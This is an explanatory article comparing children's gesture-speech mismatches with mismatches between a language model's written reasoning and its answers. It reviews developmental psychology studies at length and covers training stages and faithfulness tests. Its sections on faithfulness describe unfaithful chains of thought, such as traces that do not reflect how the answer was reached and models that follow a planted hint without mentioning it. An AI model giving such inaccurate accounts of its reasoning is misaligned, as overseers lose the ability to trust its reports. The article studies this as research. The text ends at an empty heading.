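# Do mismatches between a model's stated reasoning and its behaviour mark learning transitions?

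## What would it mean for a mismatch to mark learning?

When children explain how they solved a problem, they usually move their hands as they talk, and sometimes their hands and words describe different solutions. Psychologists call this a gesture-speech mismatch. *Transitions in Concept Acquisition* (Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church, 1993) describes a child working on the problem 5 + 3 + 4 = _ + 4. The child said "I added 5 plus 3 plus 4", which covers the numbers to the left of the equals sign, but pointed at the 5, the 3, the left-hand 4, the right-hand 4 and then the blank, as if adding all four numbers. The spoken procedure gives 12, the gestured one gives 16, and the right answer is 8. Children who often produce mismatches on a problem are more likely than others to benefit from a lesson on it.

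Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can also give two accounts of one problem. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many current models write out a series of steps before they answer. Researchers call these steps the model's stated reasoning, its chain of thought or its trace. In an invented response to the child's problem, a model writes that the numbers on the left add up to 12, so the blank must be 12, and then gives 8 as its final answer. The answer is right, but the steps are wrong and do not lead to it.

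Do responses like this become more common while a model is acquiring an ability? Here, a mismatch is a single response in which two channels convey different information. The gap is how often or how strongly mismatches occur across many responses at one point in training. A learning transition is the stretch of training in which performance on a task moves from one fairly stable level or method to another.

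### How a model acquires an ability

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Most of those steps happen during pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data and intermediate models from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a shorter stage on 100 billion selected tokens. The developers deliberately included some reasoning traces in this second stage, so the model had already been trained on worked solutions before anyone trained it specifically to write them.

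That specific training comes afterwards and, for the "Think" version of Olmo 3, has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses, including both the steps and the answer. In preference optimisation (here, DPO), it receives pairs of responses, one marked as better, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own responses, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the responses that pass more probable. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the smaller Think model's training used about 2.3 million traces written by two other models for SFT, 200,000 pairs for DPO, and 105,000 prompts for RLVR.

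These stages put quite different pressure on the trace. For a model that learns from worked examples, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, write the quantity that training tries to raise as

log p(trace | question) + log p(answer | trace, question).

When training scores the reasoning steps as well as the answer, the two may still improve at different speeds. Plain reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores only the final answer. A response with wrong steps and a right answer gets the same reward as a sound one, so training reinforces the wrong steps too. The gap between reasoning and answer therefore probably behaves differently under the two kinds of training.

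To follow these changes, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. They can put the same questions to each copy and compare the results. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses checkpoints that developers released after each training stage. For the older OLMo 2 there are four, from the pretrained model to the final one. That is enough to show that DPO, for example, changed something, but not to detect a gap that opened and closed within a stage. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, train very small models themselves, which makes it practical to test them every 1,000 steps. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) argues for this kind of tracking in models that reason in hidden internal states instead of words. Testing only the finished model can show that these states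 matter little to its answers, but not how that came about.

The best-known kind of abrupt learning transition is grokking, a late and fairly sudden move from memorising training examples to answering new ones correctly. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network on division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. They presented every number as an arbitrary symbol and trained the network on half of all the possible equations. Its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect before step 1,000. On the other half, it improved very little until about step 100,000 and caught up only near step 1,000,000. Accuracy on both halves therefore barely changed between steps 1,000 and 100,000, so another signal that did change during that time would be useful.

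Grokking is an extreme case, however. Power and colleagues found that the two accuracy curves stay closer together with more training data, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed until then. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) has since looked for delayed generalisation in ordinary pretraining, using pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. A learning transition can also be less dramatic, such as a steady climb in accuracy from 20% to 90%.

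### Faithfulness and how to test it

Faithfulness is roughly the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what determined its answer. Wang and colleagues and *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) both acknowledge that there is no agreed definition beyond this. Researchers use two kinds of test, and the same model can pass one and fail the other.

A consistency test checks whether the written steps and the answer agree with each other and with the correct solution. An intervention test changes the input, the written steps or the network's internal states and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the models work modulo 97 and the problem is 2 × 9 − 19. The correct step is 18 − 19 and the correct answer is 96, because −1 is equivalent to 96 modulo 97. A model that writes exactly this passes the consistency test. Suppose the 18 in its written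 step is replaced with 50 and the model then finishes the problem. If it works from the step, it will answer 31. If it computes the answer directly from the original problem, it will still answer 96. A consistency test can't distinguish these two kinds of model, because they write the same text until the step is edited.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models tasks in which a rule determines the answer from the intermediate steps, such as adding up the ticked items on a marking scheme to get a grade. They then edited the steps and asked for the answer again. On a fact-checking task, the answers matched the models' own steps about 72% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited steps only 49% of the time. When the largest model predicted the output of a short program, the figures were 74% and 16%.

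Those numbers do not all measure bad reasoning. After the edit, a model still has the original question in its input, so if the edit added an error to its steps, an answer based on the question may be better. Some failures are mistakes in applying the rule, and most of the problem disappeared when Somov and colleagues let the models use an external tool for that last calculation. Han and colleagues partly address this by not marking a response down for consistency when it departs from a planted argument, provided it explicitly identifies what was wrong with the argument. But they also require the planted argument to change the model's reasoning or its answer. This seems harsh, because a model that identifies the planted error, explains it and keeps its original reasoning and answer still counts as unfaithful.

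Other interventions don't change the written steps. In a hint test, the experimenter puts a suggested answer in the prompt and checks whether a model that follows the suggestion mentions it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) switches off the internal features that are active both when the model answers directly and when it reasons in writing, and measures how far the probability of the answer drops.

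### Two opposite kinds of mismatch

When the correct solution is known, a consistency test sorts every response into one of four cells. Wang and colleagues classify their models' output this way. Here are the four cells for the child's problem, with invented responses.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace right** | Writes "12 − 4 = 8", answers 8 | Writes "12 − 4 = 8", answers 12 |
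| **Trace wrong** | Writes "the left side is 12, so the blank is 12", answers 8 | Writes "the left side is 12, so the blank is 12", answers 12 |

The two off-diagonal cells are both mismatches, but in opposite directions. When the trace is wrong and the answer is right, the model's behaviour is ahead of its stated reasoning. It may have reached 8 through a memorised answer, a shortcut, a lucky guess or a real skill that the trace does not yet express. When the trace is right and the answer is wrong, the stated reasoning is ahead of the behaviour. The model can write out the procedure, but its answer comes from somewhere else. A researcher who adds the two cells together may report a constant gap while one kind of mismatch becomes rarer and the other more common.

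The cell where both the reasoning and the answer are wrong includes a model that writes 12 and answers 12, which is mistaken but consistent, and a model that writes 12 and answers 16, which also contradicts itself. The second is much closer to the child at the blackboard problem, whose words and hands were each wrong in a different way. Seccia and Goldin-Meadow (2024), in *Gestures can help children learn mathematics*, note that children with two incorrect strategies, one in speech and one in gesture, are also ready to learn. A table based only on correctness doesn't separate these contradictions from consistent errors. Wang and colleagues class the entire cell as unfaithful, whereas Han and colleagues, who keep faithfulness separate from accuracy, would count a wrong trace that leads to the matching wrong answer as consistent.

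Even for a single cell, the size of the gap depends on the denominator. Suppose a checkpoint answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Its trace is wrong on 100 questions, and 40 of those still end in a right answer. Wang and colleagues report both the share of wrong traces that reach a right answer, here 40%, and the share of right answers that come with a wrong trace, here 5%. Pengmei and colleagues subtract the share of questions with both a right answer and a right trace from the share with a right answer, which gives 80 − 76, or 4 percentage points. All three figures describe the same 40 responses and leave out the 140 in which the trace was right but the answer was wrong.

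### Marker, predictor or cause

The claim that mismatches go with learning can mean three things. Mismatches could be a marker, meaning that the gap between stated reasoning and behaviour is larger during a transition than before or after it. They could be a predictor, meaning that the gap appears before the transition and forecasts gains that accuracy alone does not. Or they could be a cause, meaning that they help produce the learning. People often read evidence for the first claim as support for the other two.

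To show that the gap marks a learning transition, a researcher needs checkpoints close enough together to cover the change and the stable stretches on either side, and must date the transition by performance, not by the gap. A gap can also appear simply because accuracy is rising. A model that starts with everything wrong and ends with everything right has no mismatches at either end, but it will have some in between unless the steps and answer for each problem become correct at the same time. If steps and answers were each right half the time and unrelated to one another, half of all responses would have correct steps with a wrong answer, or the reverse. A more telling test compares two tasks on which the model scores the same, one where it is improving and one where it is stuck. If the gap is larger on the first, it is related to learning and not just to intermediate accuracy.

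A predictor has to pass a harder test, and psychologists worked out much of it decades ago. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues observe that readiness to learn is easy to identify in retrospect, since whoever learned was ready. They adopt two standards from an earlier critic, Brainerd. First, researchers must measure progress rather than the level a child reaches. In older studies, the supposedly "transitional" children finished higher mainly because they had started higher. Second, the measure of learning must differ from the measure used to pick out the likely learners. In the equation study, none of the children could solve any problems at the start, so differences in starting scores could not explain the result. Mismatch still helped to predict success when the analysis included age, school grade and mathematical ability.

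The equivalent test for models would be to take checkpoints or tasks with equal accuracy, measure the gap for each, and see whether larger gaps go with larger gains later. It would be easy to violate Brainerd's demand for separate measures by accident. If the gap is answer accuracy minus joint accuracy, where both the answer and the trace must be correct, and "learning" is a later rise in joint accuracy, then a low joint score produces both a large gap and more room to improve. The gap would then correlate with later gains even if it added no information beyond joint accuracy.

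Observation alone cannot show that mismatches cause learning. A researcher would have to start several copies of a model from one checkpoint, vary how often their traces and answers conflict, keep the rest of training the same, and compare how fast they learn. This is difficult to do cleanly because examples with contradictory steps are also worse examples. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues argue mostly for the reverse, that the transition causes the mismatch because the child is considering two ideas about one problem at the same time. The mismatch can then help the child if an adult notices it and adjusts the teaching. The automatic checker in RLVR makes no such adjustment, because it checks only the final answer and ignores the steps.

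## What did the studies of children find?

In the main experiments, each child takes a pretest, solving a set of problems and explaining the answers. An adult then teaches a lesson on the same idea, and the child takes a post-test. The researchers count the mismatches in the pretest explanations and check whether children with more mismatches gained more from the lesson. Children with the same pretest score can differ greatly in how much a lesson helps them, and the researchers want to predict which children will benefit more.

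Goldin-Meadow and colleagues recount work from 1976 in which Robert Siegler gave 5- and 8-year-olds problems about a balance scale. Many children of both ages used the same incomplete rule: the side with more weight goes down, however far the weights are from the middle. After instruction, the 8-year-olds were more likely to learn a better rule. Their head movements before the instruction had suggested that they were noticing the distances, while the 5-year-olds gave no such sign. The movements may therefore have marked a readiness to learn, but the three-year age gap may explain most of the difference instead. A stronger test needed a systematic way to score what children's movements conveyed, and some control for age.

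### Water in a glass and a dish

Ruth Breckinridge Church and Susan Goldin-Meadow published that test in 1986, using conservation tasks, which check whether a child understands that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes. In one task, an adult pours water from a tall glass into a low, wide dish and asks whether the amount is still the same. Many young children think there is now less.

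Church and Goldin-Meadow gave a series of these tasks to children aged 5 to 8 and collected six explanations from each child. One boy said the dish held less water because it was short and the glass was tall, and he marked the two heights with his palm. His speech and gesture match, since both are about height. A girl also talked about height ("the dish is lower than the glass"), but she made a wide C shape with her hand near the dish and a narrower one near the glass. This is a mismatch, because her gesture showed width. It is promising because height alone suggests that the amount has changed, but a child who puts height and width together can see that the extra width makes up for the lost height.

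Children's gestures can also show much more understanding than their words. Seccia and Goldin-Meadow describe a child looking at two rows with the same number of checkers after an adult had spread one row out. The child said that the spread-out row now had more because "you moved them". As he spoke, he pointed to the first checker in each row, then the second in each, and so on. Pairing the checkers like this is a good way to find out that the rows still have the same number, even though he said they did not.

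The researchers coded the gestures with the sound off, because anyone who hears an explanation may read its words into the gestures. They coded the speech with the picture off. They had decided in advance what each gesture meant by observing which spoken explanations it usually accompanied in a pilot group.

Church and Goldin-Meadow called children who produced many mismatches "discordant" and the rest "concordant". In the 1986 study, 46% of the children were discordant. The instruction was fairly light and involved manipulating the objects. They counted a child as improved only if the child afterwards gave a correct reason for conservation that had not appeared in the pretest. Discordant children were more likely to improve.

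This measure of learning has a small problem because it partly overlaps with the measure used to predict it. The new reasons were spoken, and speech is also one half of every mismatch. Church later repeated the analysis using the children's judgements about whether the amount had changed. The children with many mismatches were again more likely to improve and to keep the improvement. Mismatch still helped to predict success after Church accounted for the children's ages and how many correct judgements and reasons they had given at the start.

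### Equations with numbers on both sides

Michelle Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow published the second experiment in 1988. It tested whether the finding would hold for older children and a more abstract idea, mathematical equivalence, which is the understanding that the two sides of an equation stand for the same quantity. Each child solved and explained six problems like 5 + 3 + 4 = _ + 4.

The answer is 8, but children who do not yet understand equivalence tend to use one of two wrong procedures, adding either the numbers up to the equals sign (12) or all the numbers (16). To code an explanation, the researchers identify the procedure in the child's speech and the procedure in the gestures, then compare them. The first two rows of the table are real responses that Goldin-Meadow and colleagues report, and the second is the mismatch described earlier. The last two rows are invented to illustrate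 the coding.

| The child says | The child's hands | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Added 5, 3, 4 and 4 to get 16 | Point at all four numbers, then the blank | Match: one wrong procedure |
| Added 5, 3 and 4 | Point at all four numbers, then the blank | Mismatch: two wrong procedures |
| Added 5 and 3 to get 8 | Sweep under the left side, then make a "take away" motion over the right-hand 4 | Mismatch: two right procedures |
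| Added 5, 3 and 4 to get 12 | Stay still | No mismatch: one wrong procedure |

Whether a child's speech or gesture is correct does not affect the coding. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues sometimes saw children describe one correct procedure in speech and a different correct one in gesture. In other cases, the gestures hold only part of a better idea. In an example published by the OECD, a third-grader given 4 + 6 + 9 = __ + 9 said that she had added all the numbers and got 28, but her gestures picked out the two sides of the equation. This does not yet solve the problem, but it is a step towards seeing that the sides must be equal.

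The 1988 study included 37 children aged 9 and 10, none of whom solved any of the pretest problems. *Is Gesture-Speech Mismatch A General Index of Transitional Knowledge?* (Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow, 1992) explains that a child was classed as discordant if at least half of the child's six explanations were mismatches. Thirteen children were discordant and 24 were concordant, including seven who never gestured.

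After a lesson on the principle of equivalence, the children took two tests. One had the same type of addition problem as the pretest, and the other had multiplication problems, to check whether the children could apply the principle to a new kind of problem. Of the discordant children, 62% succeeded on both tests, compared with 25% of the concordant children (p = .03, so a difference this large would be unusual if mismatch were unrelated to learning). The children who succeeded had produced mismatches in an average of 42% of their pretest explanations, compared with 25% for the others.

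That difference is substantial, but a teacher could not use it to predict very reliably what an individual child will do. The percentages correspond to 8 of the 13 discordant children and 6 of the 24 concordant ones. Predicting that every discordant child would succeed and every concordant child would fail would have been right for 26 of the 37 children (70%), compared with 23 (62%) for predicting that nobody would succeed.

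The result also depends on which explanations the researchers count. In 1991, Stone, Webb and Mahootian reported that mismatch did not predict learning in 15-year-olds on a different kind of task. They had counted only explanations with meaningful gestures. Suppose a child produces two mismatches, one match and three explanations in speech alone. Mismatches make up 33% of all six explanations, which would class the child as concordant, but 67% of the three with gestures, which would class the same child as discordant. When Perry and colleagues applied this second rule to their own data from 1988, the success rates were 53% for 17 discordant children and 38% for 13 concordant ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

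Perry and colleagues defend the original rule by arguing that a child who speaks without gesturing is expressing only one idea, and so belongs with the children whose words and gestures agree. This is reasonable, but it affects the result. The second rule drops the seven children who never gestured, yet the number who succeeded is still fourteen, so none of those seven succeeded. Without them, and with everyone else classified as before, the success rates are 62% and 35%, a difference that could well be chance in a group of 30. Part of the original difference is therefore between children who gesture and children who don't.

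The kind of lesson also mattered. Perry tested another lesson that taught children a procedure for solving the equations instead of the principle behind them. After this lesson, discordant and concordant children made about the same progress on the addition problems, and hardly any in either group succeeded on the multiplication problems. Perry and colleagues conclude that mismatch identifies children who are ready for a deeper change in understanding, rather than children who will pick up any new technique. They also suggest that the lesson Stone and colleagues used may have been too narrow to bring out the difference. This reasoning risks being circular if a lesson counts as a proper test only when discordant children do better after it. A generalisation test helps to avoid this because it measures the depth of learning independently of gesture.

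Goldin-Meadow and colleagues report that children often said one thing while gesturing another when explaining equivalence, which they were still learning, but not when explaining conservation, which they had already mastered. Even within mathematics, a child can produce these mismatches on one concept and not on another. This suggests that mismatches are not simply a habit some children have, since a habit should appear whatever they are explaining.

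### Before, during and after a lesson

A pretest captures only one moment. If mismatching marks a transition, it should appear after a period of consistent wrong explanations and disappear once the child has understood. Martha Alibali and Goldin-Meadow looked for this sequence in a 1993 study. They taught equivalence to a new group of fourth-graders, aged 9 or 10, and coded every explanation from the pretest through the training.

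According to Goldin-Meadow and colleagues, the children who acquired the concept went through three steps. They first expressed a single wrong procedure in both speech and gesture. Then the procedures in their speech and gesture differed. Finally, they expressed a single correct procedure in both. A researcher who counts only mismatches therefore can't distinguish a child who has not started learning from one who has finished, and also needs to check whether the child's answers are correct.

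This sequence does not guarantee that a mismatching child will finish learning. In the 1988 study, only about a third of the discordant children had become concordant and correct after the lesson. But 62% of the discordant children succeeded on both tests, so some seem to have learned to solve the problems before their explanations became concordant.

The 1993 study also suggests that the additional ideas appear in gesture but not in speech. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues listed every procedure that 58 of the children expressed in gesture, in speech or in both during their pretest explanations. The 35 discordant children had an average of 1.77 procedures that they expressed only in gesture and never in speech on any of the six problems, compared with 0.52 for the 23 concordant children. The two groups did not differ reliably in how many procedures they expressed only in speech, or in how many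 they expressed in both.

Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1993), in *Modelling Learning Using Evidence from Speech and Gesture*, propose that children can at first express correct ideas about equivalence only in gesture, and later find words for them. They assessed children at three points, with six problems each time, and classed a child as a mismatcher if at most three of the six explanations were matches. The repeated assessments make it possible to follow a child over time, but the classification is coarse, since a child who goes from three matches to four changes category.

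### Deaf children who sign

Hearing children speak with their voices and gesture with their hands, and this separation may be the only reason they can express two ideas at once. Studying deaf children who sign can test this, because they use their hands for both language and gesture. *The Importance of Gesture in Child Development*, a research brief from VL2, a centre at Gallaudet University, describes this as the question behind the study.

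In *The gestures ASL signers use tell us when they are ready to learn math* (2012), Goldin-Meadow, Shield and colleagues asked 40 deaf children to explain their solutions to equivalence problems and then gave them a math lesson. The children were 9 to 12 years old and fluent in American Sign Language (ASL), which has its own vocabulary and grammar. The researchers first had to separate the children's signs from the kind of gestures that hearing children make when explaining the same problems.

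One child solving 7 + 4 + 2 = 7 + __ explained in ASL adding the numbers on the left, which gives 13, a wrong answer. The child's hands also made gestures that were not part of ASL, and these indicated subtracting the 7 on the right from that total, which gives 6, the correct answer.

The more mismatches a child produced before the lesson, the more likely they were to improve after it. PsyPost's *Deaf children's gesture mismatches provide clues to learning moments* (2012), a release from the University of Chicago, gives the success rate as 65% for children with three or more mismatches and 23% for those with fewer. These figures are close to the 62% and 25% in the 1988 study of hearing children. Deaf children sign and gesture with the same hands, so the pattern evidently doesn't depend on using separate parts of the body, the mouth and the hands. Both groups combined a language, which has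 conventional words or signs, with gesture, which is not a language.

### Number words

In many of the earlier mismatches, a child could in principle have combined the two ideas. Height and width both matter in conservation, and a child who signs "add the left side" and gestures "subtract the 7" has described the two parts of one correct solution. *Number gestures predict learning of number words* (Gibson et al., 2019) tested mismatches in which the two answers contradict each other. For example, a young child looks at two objects and says "three" while holding up two fingers.

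The 47 children in the study were about 4 years old on average and knew the exact meaning of only "one", or of only "one" and "two". Many children this age can recite much higher numbers without knowing what quantities the words stand for. To test what each child understood, the researchers asked for a certain number of toy fish and checked how many the child handed over. Children who could reliably give one fish but not two were called "one-knowers", and those who could reliably give one or two but not three were called "two-knowers".

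The researchers then showed the children cards with pictures of objects and recorded the number words and fingers they used for each card. They focused on the two numbers just above a child's level, which were two and three for a one-knower and three and four for a two-knower. Each child had twelve chances to produce a mismatch on these numbers, and 23 of the children did so at least once. One mismatch was enough to class a child as a mismatcher, whereas the equation study required mismatches in half of all explanations. Of those 23 children, 20 held up the right number of fingers while saying the wrong word on at least one card.

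The researchers then randomly assigned the children to one of two kinds of training, each with four sessions. In the simpler kind, the children practised counting sets of objects. In the richer kind, they also heard a label for the size of each set and compared neighbouring sets, such as two beads lined up next to three. After the training, the researchers repeated the fish task. They counted a child as having learned if the child moved up at least one level, and 16 of the 47 did.

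Only the children who had produced mismatches gained more from the richer training than from counting practice. Among the children who received the richer training, the odds of moving up a level were about 14 times higher for mismatchers than for the rest. That estimate is very imprecise because each group had just 11 children. Among the children who only practised counting, mismatchers had no such advantage. In the equation studies, too, discordant children did better after a lesson on the principle but not after one on a procedure.

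This study is small, but it matters for the comparison with language models. A child who says "three" while holding up two fingers is quite similar to a model whose written steps lead to 12 but whose final answer is 8. Gibson and colleagues provide some evidence that even such a plain contradiction can go with readiness to learn, without speech and gesture containing complementary parts of a solution.

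### Children who get no lesson

In all of these experiments, the researchers provided the lesson, so they decided when the children had a chance to learn. The 1986 and 1988 studies predicted which children would benefit from instruction on conservation and equivalence. The study of deaf children did the same for equivalence, and the number-word study predicted who would benefit from the richer kind of training. None of them predicted when a child would learn without help, and a child who is ready for a lesson may not learn the same thing alone.

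Church followed children's understanding of conservation over several months without training them. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues report that many of the children who had been expressing two ideas about a problem stopped mismatching, as the children who learned equivalence in lessons had, but went back to expressing a single idea that was still wrong. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues suggest that the mismatching state is unstable, and that children who get no suitable help may return to a single wrong idea at least as often as they progress to the correct one.

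Toddlers learning to talk also produce mismatches, during everyday learning that no experimenter has started. Perry and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith of children between 16 and 22 months old, an age when many children go through a "naming explosion" and rapidly add new words. During this period, the toddlers made a relatively large number of errors such as pointing at a cow and saying "dog", even though they already knew the word "dog". These mismatches were a sign that learning was under way, but they did not predict when it would begin.

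## Why does mismatch predict learning in children?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations, and more than one could be true. Some may not apply to language models because they depend on things a model may not have, such as a teacher who notices the mismatch. Each explanation also makes a prediction that the others do not.

| Why mismatches might predict learning | What else should then be true |
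|---|---|
| The child has two ideas about each problem, and they compete | Mismatching children should work harder on the problems, even when nobody asks for an explanation |
| The child has useful knowledge that comes out in gesture but not yet in words | Only mismatches with a useful idea in the gesture should predict learning |
| The child's thinking is generally unstable | Any inconsistency should predict learning, whatever its content |
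| Adults notice the mismatches and teach those children differently | The effect should disappear when every child gets the same lesson |
| Gesturing itself helps children learn | Telling children to gesture should improve their learning |

### Two ideas at once

A child might solve a problem with one idea and think of another only when asked to justify the answer. The mismatch would then come from explaining the answer rather than from solving the problem. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues describe an experiment to test this. Researchers first used children's explanations of equivalence problems to identify those who produced many mismatches. The children then solved similar problems while trying to remember a list of words. A child who is considering two ideas about the problem should have less memory left for the words.

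Both groups got almost every problem wrong, but the mismatching children remembered fewer words, so they seem to have been working harder on the problems. A generally poor memory could also explain this, but Goldin-Meadow and colleagues say that the extra effort appeared only on problems for which the children had given mismatched explanations. The experiment doesn't identify what took up the memory. Two competing ideas would take up memory, but one idea that the child finds confusing might too.

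Goldin-Meadow and colleagues limit this account to learning in which a better rule replaces a worse one. When a child builds on a method that is already correct, or gets faster at it, there may be no competition between rules and so no reason to expect mismatches.

### Correct ideas that a child cannot yet say

In the 1993 study that followed children through their training, children's gestures often included a correct procedure that was missing from their speech, so at least one of their competing ideas was often useful. Before the lesson, 34 of the 58 children expressed at least one correct procedure. Of these, 26 had correct procedures that they expressed only in gesture, and the other eight expressed theirs in both gesture and speech. No child had a correct procedure that appeared only in speech.

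These children's answers were still wrong, so they may not have known the procedures in any useful sense. Garber, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow tested this in 1992 by asking children to rate possible solutions from 1 ("definitely not" acceptable) to 4 ("definitely" acceptable). For 4 + 3 + 5 = _ + 5, for example, a child might be asked to rate 17, the sum of all the numbers, or 12, the sum of those on the left.

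Nine of the children expressed some procedures only in gesture. They rated solutions based on those procedures 2.01 on average, compared with 1.41 for procedures they had never expressed and 3.09 for procedures they had expressed in both speech and gesture. So the gestures reflected some knowledge, but it was weak, since a rating of 2 meant "maybe not". Nine children is also a very small group.

Children also tended to learn what they had already gestured. In the 1986 conservation study, most of the children who first gave a correct spoken explanation after the lesson had gestured the same explanation before it. *Gesture analysis for physics education researchers* (Scherr, 2007) describes a similar order in physics students, who may act out the forces in a pulley system correctly while still describing and drawing them incorrectly. The right words sometimes come weeks later, and the delay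 shrinks as the student gains experience.

New ideas may appear in gesture before speech in these subjects because the subjects are partly spatial. Showing the width of a dish with a curved hand is easier than explaining how width makes up for height. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues suggest that speech could come first in a subject like moral reasoning, which people learn largely by talking.

### Is any kind of instability enough?

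Mismatch might predict learning because the gestures contain useful information, or because the child's thinking is generally unstable. The studies of conservation and equivalence could not separate these explanations, because even the wrong gestures usually contained something useful. For example, a child who points to all four numbers in 5 + 3 + 4 = _ + 4 is using the wrong procedure but has noticed the number on the right.

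In *Unpacking the Gestures of Chemistry Learners*, Ping, Church and colleagues (2021) found a task in which people often gestured ideas that were no help. They studied 43 adults who had taken some chemistry but no organic chemistry. The task involved stereoisomers, which are molecules with the same atoms and bonds in a different spatial arrangement. Those in the study were mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Participants saw six molecules, one at a time. For each, they drew a stereoisomer or said that it had none, and explained their answer. They then heard a short scripted lesson and tried six new molecules.

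The researchers sorted the strategies in the first set of explanations into six categories, based on whether a strategy was relevant and whether it appeared in speech, gesture or both. A relevant strategy might be to swap two of the groups attached to the central atom, while an irrelevant one might be to shorten a bond in the drawing.

Of the six, only relevant strategies that a person had expressed in gesture but not in speech predicted success after the lesson, with a correlation of 0.40. Irrelevant strategies did not predict success even when they appeared only in gesture, and neither did relevant strategies that people had put into words. This is hard to explain if all that matters is that the learner is confused.

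This result is fragile, however, because only nine of the 43 people got even one molecule right after the lesson, and the main statistical model used seven predictors, including the score before the lesson. Ping and colleagues did find the same pattern when they scored success in two other, more lenient ways.

The number-word study supports the same conclusion, because nearly all of the children who produced mismatches had shown the right number on their fingers at least once.

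If general instability were enough to predict learning, instability in speech alone should predict it too. A child might explain one conservation problem by height and the next by width without producing a mismatch. The supposedly "transitional" children in the older studies that Brainerd criticised were inconsistent in a related way, getting some conservation tasks right and others wrong, and they made no more progress than the rest. Church examined mismatch alongside other signs of change in *Using gesture and speech to capture transitions in learning* (1999). Ping and colleagues cite that paper in contrast to research suggesting that variability of any kind precedes learning.

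Instability may still make a learner more open to change, but the evidence suggests that a useful idea in the gesture makes that change more likely to be an improvement.

### Do adults make the difference?

Adults can pick up what a child gestures without realising it. In a 1992 experiment by Goldin-Meadow, Wein and Chang, teachers and college students watched videos of children explaining conservation. They were less certain about what the mismatching children understood, and they often credited a child with an idea that appeared only in gesture, though few mentioned gestures. For example, one adult credited the boy with pairing up the checkers, which he had done only by pointing.

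That was a fairly easy test. As Goldin-Meadow and Sandhofer (1999) point out, experiments like this one used gestures selected for their clarity and showed them more than once. But Goldin-Meadow and colleagues also report that when untrained adults taught conservation to one child at a time, they put more emphasis on the principles behind conservation with mismatching children. For equivalence, this kind of lesson helped mismatching children most.

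Mismatches could therefore lead to better lessons in everyday teaching, but adults can miss them. Scherr describes three students discussing whether a thrown object stops moving at the top of its path. One student, Jenny, murmured "if it stopped" while tracing half of the curve with her hand, but a teaching assistant began talking about something else. About forty seconds later, Jenny repeated the gesture, this time letting her hand drop straight down from the top, as the object would if it had really stopped. The group had the right answer within seconds.

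The chemistry result can't be due to adults adapting their teaching, because everyone heard the same scripted lesson. That explanation also doesn't easily fit the results of *More gestures than answers* (Pine, Lufkin and Messer, 2004), which is important because it came from a different research group. The researchers re-examined videos of children aged 5 to 9 trying to balance wooden beams on a support. Some beams were heavier at one end and balanced only off-centre. A child might say that a beam balanced "because it is in the middle" while gesturing about weight.

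Of the 99 children who still had something to learn, 36 produced at least one mismatch. After watching an adult balance two beams, 78% of these 36 moved to a higher level of understanding, compared with about half of the others. The researchers had randomly assigned some children only to watch and others to watch and explain what they saw.

| | Mismatching children who improved | Other children who improved |
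|---|---|---|
| Watched only | 72% | 41% |
| Watched and explained | 83% | 62% |

An adult who silently balances two beams has little chance to adapt the lesson, yet the mismatching children who only watched still did better.

This study also complicates the earlier finding, for equivalence and number words, that mismatching children had an advantage only with richer lessons. Here, their advantage was statistically reliable only in the less effective lesson, where children watched. Pine and colleagues suggest that children who are ready to learn can manage with less help. But the percentages don't establish that the advantage differed between the two lessons, and a direct test for a difference was not significant. A second measure, the number of off-centre beams a child could balance, did give some evidence of a difference.

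### Does gesturing itself help?

Goldin-Meadow (2024), in *The Mind Hidden in Our Hands*, argues that gestures can change what a learner thinks as well as reveal it. One possible reason is that gesturing reduces the load on memory. Scherr cites evidence that people who gesture while explaining a maths problem remember more of an unrelated list.

To test whether gesturing helps, researchers have to decide who gestures and how. Broaders and colleagues did this in a 2007 experiment and found the effect stated in their paper's title, *Making children gesture brings out implicit knowledge and leads to learning*. *Make Gestures to Learn* reports that people learned anatomy better when they reproduced gestures than when they only watched them. In *The effects of gesture and action training on the retention of math equivalence* (2024), experimenters instructed children to make gestures or move objects,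 and those who gestured retained more four weeks later.

These experiments are good evidence that gesturing can help people learn. They are weaker evidence about mismatches, because a gesture chosen by an experimenter can teach a child a new strategy, while a child who mismatches spontaneously already has the strategy their gesture expresses.

*Effects of Learning With Gesture on Children's Understanding of a New Language Concept* comes closer to testing mismatch itself. While learning about palindromes, some children made gestures that matched their speech, some made gestures that added to it, and some only spoke. Children with weaker skills in handling the sounds of language were about equally likely to succeed in all three groups, and gesturing was related to learning only for the other children. This suggests that mismatch doesn't help every child, even when an experimenter supplies it.

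Children can also learn without mismatching. In the 1993 training study, some children who never gestured before or during the lesson still learned equivalence. Perry and colleagues think children learn by resolving a conflict in their understanding, and that the mismatch only reflects this conflict.

Goldin-Meadow and colleagues proposed a way to test whether mismatch itself helps children learn or is only a sign that they have two ideas about a problem. The word-memory test could identify children who never gesture but seem to have two ideas about each problem. If those children learn as much as the ones who mismatch, the mismatch is only a sign. The researchers expected them to learn from a lesson, but perhaps somewhat less than the children who mismatch.

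### Doubts about the evidence

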